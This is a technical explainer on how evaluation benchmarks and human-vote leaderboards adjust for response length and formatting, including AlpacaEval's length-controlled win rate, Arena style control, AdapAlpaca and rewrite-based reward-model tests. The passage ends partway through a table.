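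The length-controlled win rate is a single point on this curve, 40.1%. It means that the judge would prefer the baseline at equal length, although it prefers the evaluated model's longer responses. Compared with the 50% that the baseline would score against itself, the model's disadvantage is 9.9 points. This is a controlled direct effect of the model, with the length difference held at zero, and AlpacaEval's documentation uses the same term. (With length itself as the mediator, it is closer to the natural direct effect.)

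The length-controlled win rate therefore doesn't measure the effect of length, because a judge with a strong length preference and a judge with none could both produce 40.1%.

The fitted curve does contain estimates of length's effect. Suppose half of the model's responses are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and half are three standard deviations longer. The raw win rate is 57.5%, and the length adjustment lowers it by 17.4 points. This drop is the shift effect of bringing every response to the baseline's length. The average derivative effect is only 4.2 points per standard deviation, because the responses are on the flatter part of the curve. Multiplying it by the average excess length of two standard deviations predicts a change of 8.5 points, less than half of the 17.4-point drop.

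Length coefficients can't be compared directly between models, because each model has its own standard deviation $s$. A coefficient that gives a slope of 3.8 points per 100 characters at equal length when $s$ is 500 characters gives a slope of only 1.9 when $s$ is 1,000.

The instruction term can change the average win rate even if the term itself averages zero. If it were +1 for half of the instructions and −1 for the other half, the predicted win rates at equal length would be 64.6% and 19.8%. Their average is 42.2%, not 40.1%, because the logistic function is curved.

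### What the adjustment assumes

The curve must be shaped roughly like tanh. In log-odds, the gain from being one standard deviation longer therefore equals the loss from being one standard deviation shorter, and the effect cannot reverse as length increases. Real judges may not behave this way. In Hu and colleagues' test with requested lengths, GPT-4's win rate peaked at 600–800 words and then fell.

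If the regression assumes the wrong shape for the effect of length, the adjusted win rate can be biased even when the regression fits the data perfectly. Suppose a judge penalises short responses but gives no bonus to long ones. The log-odds that it chooses the model are −0.4 when the model's response is of equal or greater length and −1.0 when it is one standard deviation shorter. If half of the model's responses are one standard deviation longer and half are one standard deviation shorter, the regression puts the log-odds at equal length midway, at −0.7. The adjusted win rate is then 33.2%, although the judge would choose the model 40.1% of the time at equal length.

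The regression also needs enough pairs of responses with similar lengths. If half of a model's responses are two standard deviations longer than the baseline's and the other half are four, the length term is almost constant, and the regression can hardly distinguish it from the model term. Three very different pairs of coefficients for these terms give nearly the same predictions for the existing responses.

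| Model term | Length coefficient | Predicted at 2 SD | Predicted at 4 SD | Adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.6 | 2.0 | 58.1% | 59.8% | 16.8% |
| −0.4 | 0.8 | 59.2% | 59.9% | 40.1% |
| 0.39 | 0 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |

With about 400 yes-or-no verdicts at each length, sampling error alone is about 2.5 points, so the data could not reliably distinguish the three. The adjusted rate would depend mostly on the penalty for large coefficients, which shrinks the length coefficient towards zero, so the rate would still include most of a length bonus.

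*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check for this problem. The paper describes a finetuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose responses averaged 1,883 characters more than the original model's. The finetuned model's length-controlled win rate seemed too high given its results on MixEval-Hard, a test with known correct answers. The paper suggests that missing support may be the reason but does not test this.

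Finally, the model and instruction terms must capture all confounding. As in Ansari and colleagues' medical rankings, a model may write more on questions that it can answer better, and the adjustment then removes credit for better answers. The instruction term accounts only for differences in difficulty that the models share, not for one model's particular strengths.

### Results from 2024

Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment on the AlpacaEval leaderboard in March 2024 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so their results apply to that judge and to the models of that time. Responses from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 averaged 1,140 characters, compared with 2,049 for the baseline. The adjustment raised GPT-4's win rate from 15.8% to 30.2% and moved it up 20 places. Responses from a version of Mistral that Snorkel had trained on preferences averaged 2,616 characters. The adjustment lowered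 that model's win rate from 34.9% to 30.0% and moved it down eight places.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* checks its leaderboard against Chatbot Arena, where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. Adjusting for length raised the rank correlation across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98. This is a useful improvement, but the evidence for it is modest with so few models (p = 0.07). The closer match also does not show that the adjusted rate is free of length effects. If Arena voters favour longer responses too, the correlation may have risen only because their preference is weaker than GPT-4 Turbo's.

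In a more direct test, the researchers varied how much six models wrote by asking them either to be as concise as possible while still giving the necessary information, or to "Answer with as much detail as possible." With the ordinary prompt, the baseline model scores 50% against itself by definition. Its raw win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one. After adjusting for length, its win rate ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%.

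| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Difference | Adjusted, concise | Adjusted, detailed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.4 | 41.9% | 51.6% | 9.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 10.9 | 23.0% | 23.2% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 13.8 | 21.6% | 33.8% | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 15.2 | 18.2% | 30.3% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 5.4 | 15.8% | 22.0% | 6.2 |
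| Alpaca-7B | 2.0% | 2.9% | 0.9 | 4.5% | 6.8% | 2.3 |

The paper measures sensitivity to the prompts as the standard deviation of a model's win rates, normalised for their size. The adjustment reduced this from about 25% to 10%. In percentage points, however, the difference between prompts shrank substantially only for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral. It barely shrank for the older GPT-4 and Claude, and grew slightly for the two weakest models. Adjusted win rates for these models are much higher than the raw ones, so a similar difference in points is a smaller fraction of the win rate.

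The remaining differences may partly reflect content. A concise response usually leaves something out, and a judge might prefer the detailed one even if filler made their lengths equal. In that case, the regression correctly assigns part of the difference to the model term. But the differences could also remain because the regression uses the wrong curve for length, or because the penalty has made the length coefficient too small. Separating these explanations would require versions of the same response at different lengths.

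In the last test, the researchers tried to inflate the length-controlled win rate by cutting GPT-4's responses to a few characters, except where a response was much better than the baseline's and about equally long. Every short response was now bad, which created the confounding described above. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but a regression without a penalty on the length coefficient attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. With a weak penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2% and hardly changed the rates of models whose responses had not been manipulated.

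Even without the penalty, the attack would not have helped GPT-4 on the leaderboard, where its versions had adjusted rates of at least 30.2% with their ordinary responses. But it added 22 points to the adjusted rate for responses that the judge almost always rejected, and the penalty reduces that gain without removing it.

The researchers also compared two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate splits the instructions by whether the evaluated model's response is longer or shorter than the baseline's, then averages the two groups' win rates with equal weight. If a model wins 57% of the comparisons in which its response is longer and 25% of those in which it is shorter, its balanced rate is 41%, whatever the size of the groups. If only ten responses were shorter, changing one verdict among them would move the balanced rate by five points.

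The length-normalised win rate divides the raw rate by a logistic function of the average length difference. It doesn't require pairs of responses with similar lengths, but the two models' rates may not add up to 100%.

| Measure | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to the prompts | Gain from the truncation attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
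| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

The length-balanced rate did worst against truncation because the few responses that the attacker left long received half of the total weight. The length-normalised rate resisted the attack better than the regression did, but was otherwise slightly less effective.

### Matching the lengths before judging

Hu and colleagues' AdapAlpaca benchmark matches each response with a reference in the same length range instead of adjusting the win rate afterward. The references are GPT-4's answers in the five requested length ranges. The judge compares a 150-word response with the reference from the 0–200 range, and a 450-word response with the one from the 400–600 range.

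AdapAlpaca avoids predicting verdicts at lengths that a model never produces, and it needs no assumption about the shape of the curve. But it measures how the baseline does at the evaluated model's length, whereas AlpacaEval's adjustment estimates how the evaluated model would do at the baseline's usual length. If one model's responses improve more with extra length, the two methods can give different results even if both are correct.

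The matching is also coarse. References in the 200–400 range average 355 words, so a 210-word response is typically compared with a much longer one. A 190-word response would be compared with references that average 146 words. Adding a few words can therefore turn a length advantage into a disadvantage. Narrower ranges would help but would require more reference answers. Asking GPT-4 for a particular length can also affect the quality of its answer, and the method relies on that quality staying the same.

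Hu and colleagues used the benchmark to study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. DPO made the responses of three TÜLU 2 models 39% to 45% longer.

| Model | Gain on AlpacaEval (points) | Gain on AdapAlpaca (points) |
|---|---|---|
| TÜLU 2 7B | 4.7 | 3.2 |
| TÜLU 2 13B | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| TÜLU 2 70B | 8.3 | 7.0 |

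On this measure, between two thirds and five sixths of the improvement remains after matching. But the comparison isn't quite like for like, because many of the longer responses would have moved from the 0–200 range to the 200–400 range, where the references are stronger as well as longer.

Hu and colleagues also argue that human votes support their method. They collected votes on the concise and detailed answers, and on answers from a "Quality Enhancement" prompt that asks for relevance and logic as well as detail. People compared each kind of answer with GPT-4's ordinary responses and, separately, with the length-matched references.

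| GPT-4's responses | Length-controlled win rate | People, ordinary reference | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 35.2% | 10.8% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 54.1% | 61.6% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Quality Enhancement | 49.4% | 66.7% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

The length-controlled win rate is a prediction for responses of equal length, so people's votes against the matched references are a fairer test of it than their votes against the ordinary reference. The rates differ from the votes against the matched references by 6, 2 and 10 points, and from the votes against the ordinary reference by 24, 7 and 17 points. Hu and colleagues take the larger gaps as a sign of a faulty metric, but those votes are on responses of different lengths.

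AdapAlpaca's judge is still closer to the human results, within about one point each time. This is good evidence that GPT-4 agrees with people when the lengths are similar. It is weaker evidence against the regression, because people and AdapAlpaca's judge compared the same matched pairs, while the regression estimates the result of a different comparison. The 10-point gap for the Quality Enhancement responses is the most worrying, since overcorrection would produce a gap in that direction.

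### Use and criticism since 2025

The length-controlled win rate became AlpacaEval's default in March 2024. Researchers still report it, though AlpacaEval is no longer a frontier benchmark. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, places the benchmark in the chat era of 2022–23 and describes today's leading tests as long professional tasks that models do with tools. Most recent uses of the length-controlled rate are in research on training methods. *SP^2DPO* (2026), for example, reports it alongside the raw rate.

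Other researchers have applied the regression to new tasks. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for personalised answers. In *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026), the adjusted rates are within one or two points of the raw ones, which is unsurprising if two translations of the same text usually have similar lengths. The paper states that the regression needs about 400 items per comparison, and it reports only raw rates for each direction of translation.

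Arena-Hard-v2, another benchmark with an AI judge, now controls for length by including a length feature in the Bradley–Terry model that combines the verdicts. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) used this control to compare a training method that controls length with one that rewards only quality and produces much longer responses. After adjustment, the scores on hard prompts were 17.3 and 16.6, with overlapping intervals. The *alpaca eval* benchmark in the evaluation toolkit EvalScope supports only the raw win rate, so an AlpacaEval win rate may be raw in one study and length-controlled in another.

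The raw and length-controlled win rates can differ widely. In *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), most of the training methods raised the raw rate, but many lowered the length-controlled rate. The best method scored about 36% on the raw rate and 17% on the length-controlled rate.

Some studies interpret the margin between the two rates, meaning the adjusted rate minus the raw rate. *AdaDPO* (2026) compared its training method with ordinary DPO in 16 settings and found a larger margin for AdaDPO in 14, which the paper calls the most direct evidence of less length exploitation. But this margin grows whenever responses become shorter, and AdaDPO's were shorter in 12 of the 16 settings. In the worked example, a model with half of its responses at the baseline's length and half two standard deviations longer has a margin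 of −9.5 points. If the second half were two standard deviations shorter instead, the margin would be +8.2 points, with the same judge and the same quality at equal length. AdaDPO's higher adjusted rate in 13 settings is better evidence that its responses improved.

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) says the length correction probably caused a model's low AlpacaEval score, because its responses were about 200 characters longer than a comparison model's. If the regression is right, however, extra length does not lower the adjusted rate, since the correction only removes the bonus that length added to the raw rate. A low adjusted score would then mean that the responses were no better at equal length. The correction could explain the low score only if the regression overcorrected, which would be a fault in the metric.

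Developers can still change the adjusted rate by changing how much a model writes. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to obey length limits scored from 23% to 29%, depending only on the target length it was given. The paper treats this as a flaw that developers could exploit. As with the concise and detailed prompts, part of the change may reflect real differences in content.

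*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) shows how much the choice of adjustment can matter with newer judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the responses of ten models with those of AlpacaEval's baseline. Ayyagari then adjusted for length in two ways. One kept only the instructions where the model's response was within 25% of the baseline's length, and the other fitted a logistic regression for each model and set the length difference to zero.

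On the raw win rate, all three judges ranked Qwen3-235B above Claude Opus 4.5, whose responses were 43% shorter (1,471 characters against 2,577). After adjustment, the order depended on the judge and the method. Gemini and Sonnet, for example, put Opus first on the length-matched instructions. A disagreement between the two methods alone does not show which one is wrong, because the matched instructions may differ from the rest, each model may have a different set of them, and the regression relies on an assumed curve.

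All three judges also ranked Qwen3-Next-80B above the larger Qwen3-235B, both before and after the two adjustments. Qwen3-Next-80B wrote longer responses, but its lead remained after adjustment, so length bias is unlikely to explain it. The regression reversed Haiku's preference between two closely matched Gemini models, but their adjusted rates were only 0.9 points apart (86.3% and 85.4%). Lambert reports a standard deviation of 1.24 points between repeated runs of a recent AlpacaEval version, so a difference this small is weak evidence about which model is better.

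More broadly, equal length may be the wrong standard. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their metric assumes users want to compare models as if their responses were equally long, but people may want some of the extra length. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, in tests of the first version, crowd workers preferred the longer response 64% of the time and the GPT-4 judge 68%. The maintainers suspect that the workers favoured style over accuracy. But if some of the workers' preference was justified, setting the whole length effect to zero removes more than the judge's error.

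For simple questions, though, the baseline itself may be too long. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) collected 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, such as a request for a country's capital. They counted how many characters each of 76 models wrote beyond the shortest sufficient answer, and the typical excess varied about tenfold across models. A length-controlled win rate would not penalise that excess, because it compares the models as if both had written as much as the baseline.

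## Relative length and list counts in ratings from human votes

The same kind of regression can adjust human votes for length. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, rates language models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers to a question. In August 2024, *Does style matter?* by LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced style control, which adds length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression behind the ratings. Style control has been the leaderboard's default view since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*), and Arena's *FAQ* still describes it as an extension of the Bradley–Terry model.

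For each vote $i$, the vector $X_i$ contains 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. $Y_i$ is 1 if the left model wins and 0 if it loses. The vector $Z_i$ describes how the two answers differ in tokens, list items, headers and bold phrases. The fit chooses the model coefficients $\beta$ and the style coefficients $\gamma$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big[-Y_i\ln p_i-(1-Y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big],\qquad p_i=\text{logistic}\big(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma\big).$$

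The term in brackets is small when the predicted probability is close to the actual vote. Without $Z_i$, this is the ordinary Arena rating. Adding $Z_i$ makes $\beta$ compare the models as if their answers had the same style, and any information about length is then in $\gamma$. AlpacaEval gives each model its own length coefficient, but here all models share one. Sharing the coefficient makes the estimate more stable but assumes that extra length helps every model equally.

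### A feature that depends on the ratio

If the two answers have $L_A$ and $L_B$ tokens, the length feature is

$$z=\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B},$$

which LMSYS then standardises over all votes. LMSYS motivates the division with two pairs of answers that each differ by 20 tokens. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens are practically the same length, and the feature is 20/1,020, or 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens are very different, and it is 20/60, or 0.33.

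Only the ratio of the lengths matters. Dividing the top and bottom by $L_B$ gives $(R-1)/(R+1)$, where $R=L_A/L_B$. Writing $R$ as $e^u$ turns this into

$$z=\frac{e^u-1}{e^u+1}=\tanh\frac u2=\tanh\Big(\tfrac12\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\Big).$$

AlpacaEval also uses a tanh, but applies it to the absolute rather than relative difference in length, divided by that difference's standard deviation. The table compares AlpacaEval's feature, using an invented standard deviation of 500 tokens, with LMSYS's feature before standardisation.

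| Answer A (tokens) | Answer B (tokens) | Relative feature | Absolute feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 520 | 500 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Choosing between the relative and absolute features means assuming a shape for the dose-response curve. With the relative feature, the slope per token when both answers have length $L$ is proportional to $1/(2L)$, so adding a token to one of two 50-token answers has ten times the effect of adding a token to one of two 500-token answers. With the absolute feature, the effect is the same at both lengths.

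When one response is up to about twice as long as the other, the relative feature is close to half the logarithm of the length ratio (0.33 against 0.35 at a ratio of two), so the regression behaves much like one on log length. At larger ratios, the feature grows more slowly than the logarithm. Against a 300-token response, going from 300 to 600 tokens adds 0.33 to the feature, from 600 to 1,200 adds 0.27, and from 1,200 to 2,400 adds 0.18.

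As with AlpacaEval's regression, the votes determine the height of this curve but not its shape, and the effect cannot reverse as length increases. The formula also treats 2,000 tokens against 1,000 the same as 20 against 10, though a voter might well want the shorter answer in the first case and the longer one in the second. An analyst could test for such a difference by fitting separate coefficients for pairs of short answers and pairs of long ones.

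### Reading the coefficients

LMSYS fitted separate models to the 2024 votes using all four features, formatting alone, and length alone. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the answer's tone, which Gemini 2.0 Flash classified.

| Feature | All four (2024) | Formatting only (2024) | Length only (2024) | With emoji and tone (2025) |
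|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 | 0.2381 |
| List items | 0.031 | 0.111 | – | 0.0201 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – | 0.0290 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | – | 0.0135 |

Each coefficient is the change in the log-odds of winning when the feature rises by one standard deviation and the other terms stay fixed. Raising $e$ to the coefficient gives the factor by which the odds change. For length in 2024, $e^{0.249}$ is 1.28, so the odds are 28% higher. An answer with an even chance of winning would win 56.2% of the time, and one with a 90% chance would win 92.0%. For list items, the odds rise by 3.1%, which moves an even chance to 50.8%.

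Converting this coefficient into the effect of a doubling in length requires the standard deviation of the relative feature. If this were 0.4, being twice as long as the rival response would be 0.83 standard deviations and would raise a 50% chance of winning to 55.2%. Because the feature can't exceed 1, no amount of extra length could raise a 50% chance above 65.1%. If the standard deviation were 0.3, the two percentages would be 56.9% and 69.6%.

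*POLYRATING* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) avoids this difficulty by also reporting the average number of rating points that the longer answer gains, which is the length coefficient multiplied by the average absolute gap between the two answers on the length measure. Human votes from Chatbot Arena gave a coefficient of 131 and an average gain of 41 points, while AI judges on another set of questions gave 252 and 48. The AI judges' coefficient is almost twice as large, but their average gain is only 7 points larger because the answers they compared differed less on the length measure. For comparison, 50 points separated the first and tenth models in Chatbot Arena.

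Adding length to the regression lowers the list coefficient from 0.111 to 0.031, while adding formatting hardly changes the length coefficient. Most of the list effect in the formatting-only regression is therefore associated with length. Changes in rank are harder to predict from the coefficients.

| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
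| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Length has by far the largest coefficient, but controlling for formatting alone moves Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o-mini further than controlling for length alone. How much a model's rating changes also depends on how its style differs from other models', and a model can have unusual formatting but typical length. On the harder prompts, GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for 1st.

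Emoji made almost no difference in the 2025 fit (−0.0039). The coefficient was 0.0285 for a very positive tone and −0.0428 for a negative tone. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the adjusted ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

### List items as a dose

A list can grow only by whole items, so it has no marginal effect in the strict sense. The closest equivalent of the average derivative effect is the shift effect of one more item, $E[Y(A+1)-Y(A)]$. Averaging over current counts can hide a lot of variation, because adding the first item turns some prose into a list, while adding the tenth extends an existing list.

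Style control uses the same formula for list items as for length. The table shows the feature's value, before standardising, for an answer whose rival has no list or ten list items.

| Items in the answer | Rival has no list | Rival has 10 items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (by convention) | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.82 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.33 |

If neither answer has a list, the formula gives 0/0, and the natural choice is to count them as equal. If only the other answer has no list, a single item gives the maximum value and further items add nothing, so the treatment is effectively yes-or-no. If the other answer has ten items, the first item adds 0.18 and the tenth adds 0.05. Length doesn't have this problem because every answer has a length above zero.

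Adding 1 to the denominator would make the jump smaller. One item against none would give 0.5, and ten against none would give 0.91. A more flexible regression could use one term for having a list and another for the number of items, to estimate from the votes how much the first item's effect differs from that of each later item.

An answer's list count can rise through reformatting or through added content. Splitting a paragraph of six suggestions into six list items barely changes the length or the content. Adding a seventh suggestion adds an item, perhaps 15 tokens, and a new idea. If the regression controls for length, the list coefficient compares answers of equal length, so the one with more items must have shorter items or less prose around them. If it doesn't, the coefficient also includes any effect of the extra words.

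Response length and formatting tend to increase together when developers train a model against a reward model. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a model trained against a reward model whose data favoured longer responses. The trained model's answers became substantially longer and had substantially more headers, bold phrases and list items.

The count also ignores how much of the answer the list takes up. Three long items that make up a whole answer count the same as three short ones in an essay. The share of text inside lists would distinguish them, but none of the vote regressions described here uses it or varies the number of items experimentally. *Judging the Judges* did vary the format experimentally, but it only compared Markdown with plain prose.

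### What the votes show about lists

In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) studied 137,113 French-language votes on 116 models from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. They fitted a Bradley–Terry regression to the text visible when each person voted. The table shows how much higher the odds of winning were for each one-standard-deviation increase in a feature.

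| What else the regression includes | List items | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only which models wrote the answers | 16.8% | 22.3% | 27.0% |
| Other formatting as well | 6.6% | 9.1% | 19.0% |
| Length and language as well | 1.7% | 6.8% | 11.0% |

The last estimate for lists is not statistically significant. It is based on somewhat fewer votes, but the smaller set does not explain the decline. For bold, the formatting-only estimate on that set is 20.4%, slightly higher than on the full set.

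All three figures for lists accurately describe the votes. The 16.8% applies to answers with more list items and everything that usually comes with them, while the 1.7% applies to answers with more items but the same length, formatting and measured language. Someone planning to add an eleventh suggestion to a list of ten can't use either figure directly, because the regression doesn't measure whether the suggestion is any good.

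These percentages are also on a different scale from Arena's. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference between the two answers, so in their regression the tenth item changes the log-odds by as much as the first. An answer with 60 items also has a great deal of influence. For the last row, they limit that influence by capping differences at the 1st and 99th percentiles.

Length itself was associated with 8.3% higher odds per standard deviation. This figure also needs careful interpretation, because one of the language features was the share of distinct words in the answer. That share falls automatically as a text gets longer, so the two features partly explain the same votes.

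*RSI Arena* found a much larger role for lists. In this experiment, ten AI agents each trained a language model from the same base, and people compared these models with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The agents then received the votes and trained their models further before a second round of voting. Huang, Wang and colleagues used Arena's features and estimated the coefficients separately for each round, from 795 votes in the first and 1,096 in the second.

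| Round (95% intervals in brackets) | Length | List items | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.169 (−0.036 to 0.370) | 0.294 (0.118 to 0.485) | −0.007 (−0.190 to 0.174) | 0.223 (0.030 to 0.445) |
| Second | 0.394 (0.242 to 0.559) | 0.222 (0.065 to 0.366) | 0.117 (−0.016 to 0.252) | −0.007 (−0.162 to 0.164) |

The list coefficients are seven to nine times Arena's 0.031, which lies outside both intervals. A difference in standard deviations is unlikely to explain the gap. The relative feature runs from −1 to 1, so its standard deviation is at most 1, and Arena's would have to be below 0.14 to account for a sevenfold gap. It would be about 0.14 if just 2% of Arena's votes compared an answer that had a list with one that did not. The voters and the models were different, though, and some of the first round's voters were attending a conference on language models.

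Individual coefficients are unstable in such a small sample. The coefficient for bold fell from 0.223 to almost nothing between the rounds, while the one for length more than doubled. Yet the four coefficients add up to 0.68 in the first round and 0.73 in the second, so an answer one standard deviation ahead on all four features had about twice the odds of winning both times. I think these results establish fairly well that people like long, formatted answers, but not how much each feature contributes.

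In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes, but this raw share also reflects which models wrote the longer answers and how they formatted them. Based on the length coefficient for the same round, a one-standard-deviation increase in length would raise an even chance of winning to only 54%, and the coefficient's interval includes zero.

Liu (2026) reports a similar result in a blog analysis of 98,000 Arena votes and 11 style features. Word count was the strongest predictor of winning, and more bullet points slightly lowered the chance of winning. But when the competing models had similar overall win rates, the word-count coefficient dropped from 0.58 to 0.14, and bullet points became more useful for predicting the winner. The larger coefficient is probably partly due to better models writing more.

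### Absolute differences in SEAL Showdown

The data company Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard, on which users of its chat application occasionally compare their current model with another. The regression in the company's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) controls for the absolute difference in tokens, the difference in the number of Markdown elements, and the difference in loading time. The Markdown count combines list items, headers and bold phrases, so the regression cannot estimate the effect of lists separately.

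In the raw data, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The two figures presumably add up to less than 100% because of ties. Leaving ties aside, the longer answer's odds were about 3.35 to 1. If the log-odds were proportional to the difference in tokens, 20 extra tokens would raise the odds by 1.2%, whether the rival had 20 tokens or 500, and 4,000 extra tokens would give a 92% win rate. Arena's feature would have very different values for the two 20-token gaps and would level off for large gaps.

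Controlling for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for Markdown alone left Gemini 2.5 Pro in first place and moved o3, which often answered in plain text, from ninth to fifth.

Users also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate the wait with more careful thought, but adds that unobserved confounders could explain the pattern. Including loading time may change what the length coefficient measures. If longer answers take longer to load, the coefficient describes the effect of extra tokens with loading time held fixed.

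### Length as a stand-in for substance

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and that length may correlate with substantive quality. It gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Like AlpacaEval's regression, style control does not account for a model writing more on the questions it answers well.

In *RSI Arena*, the median answer of the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 to 508 tokens between the two rounds. Its style-controlled rating, which is supposed to exclude the benefit of length, rose from 207 points below NVIDIA's model to 35 points below. Further training may have improved the answers, and the longer answers had room for more content. But the relative length feature may have under-corrected for such a large difference in length. The ratings alone are not enough to separate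 these explanations.

External benchmarks have not shown whether adjusted rankings are better. In the French data, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places, but Zilinskas and colleagues found no evidence that the new ranking measured capability better. They recommend publishing both rankings because removing the association with length may also remove credit for complete answers.

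In 2024, LMSYS said in Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang's post *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that it looked forward to running randomised trials of length and Markdown. Arena's current copy of the post still describes them as future work. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records changes in method from July 2025 to late October 2026 and mentions no such trial, though Arena could have run one without listing it.

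The changelog shows that Arena doesn't expect style to affect votes the same way everywhere. In August 2025, it noticed that style had different effects on votes when models searched the web, and it returned the search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley–Terry ratings while it studied the difference.

A trial of lists could be fairly simple. The site could take an answer with ten items and randomly show the original, a version with the items merged into five, or a version written as a paragraph, keeping the wording almost unchanged. A trial of length would be harder because someone has to decide which words to add or remove.

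## Comparing a response with one large rewrite

A researcher can ask a language model to change a response's length instead of deciding which words to add or remove. The usual experiment has two levels of length. The researcher labels each response long or short, has the model lengthen the short ones and shorten the long ones, and compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. Reber and colleagues gave GPT-4o the instruction "Adjust this answer so it's longer, but change *nothing* else", or the same instruction with "shorter". Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost only about $60.

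The effect on the untreated is the average increase in score from lengthening the short responses. The effect on the treated is the average score of the long responses minus that of their shortened versions. The average treatment effect is the mean of the two, weighted by the numbers of short and long responses.

The two effects can differ even if every response follows the same curve. In the earlier invented example, the scores of all four responses rise by 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens, stay flat up to 300 and then fall by 0.0005 per token. Suppose the rewriter doubles the short responses (50 and 80 tokens) and halves the long ones (150 and 400). The short responses gain 0.5 and 0.2, so the average effect on the untreated is 0.35. A developer who wants to lengthen short answers needs this figure. The 150-token response scores 0.25 more than its halved version, and the 400-token response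 scores 0.05 less, so the average effect on the treated, which is the relevant figure for trimming long answers, is 0.10.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a different attribute. Someone asks whether a MacBook has three or four legs. Adding a clarification to the lower-scored answer raised its score by 5.6 points, while removing the clarification from the higher-scored answer lowered its score by only 0.3.

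### Why RATE rewrites twice

GPT-4o also makes unrequested changes, such as correcting spelling mistakes. If the reward model penalizes spelling mistakes, these corrections raise the rewrite's score for reasons unrelated to its length.

In an invented example, a reward model adds 0.2 if an answer is long and subtracts 0.5 for spelling mistakes. The long answer has spelling mistakes, the short answer has none, and the rewriter always corrects any mistakes. The single-rewrite estimate compares the original with its rewrite. The double-rewrite estimate, which RATE uses, compares that rewrite with a second rewrite that returns it to the original's length category.

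| | Original | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | Double-rewrite estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer with mistakes | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Short answer without mistakes | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average | | | | −0.05 | 0.2 |

The single-rewrite average has the wrong sign, but the double-rewrite estimate is correct for both answers because it compares only texts that GPT-4o has cleaned up.

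Let $r(y)$ be the score of response $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y,1)$ and $\text{Re}(y,0)$ be the longer and shorter rewrites of $y$. The estimates for one response are as follows.

| | Single rewrite | Double rewrite |
|---|---|---|
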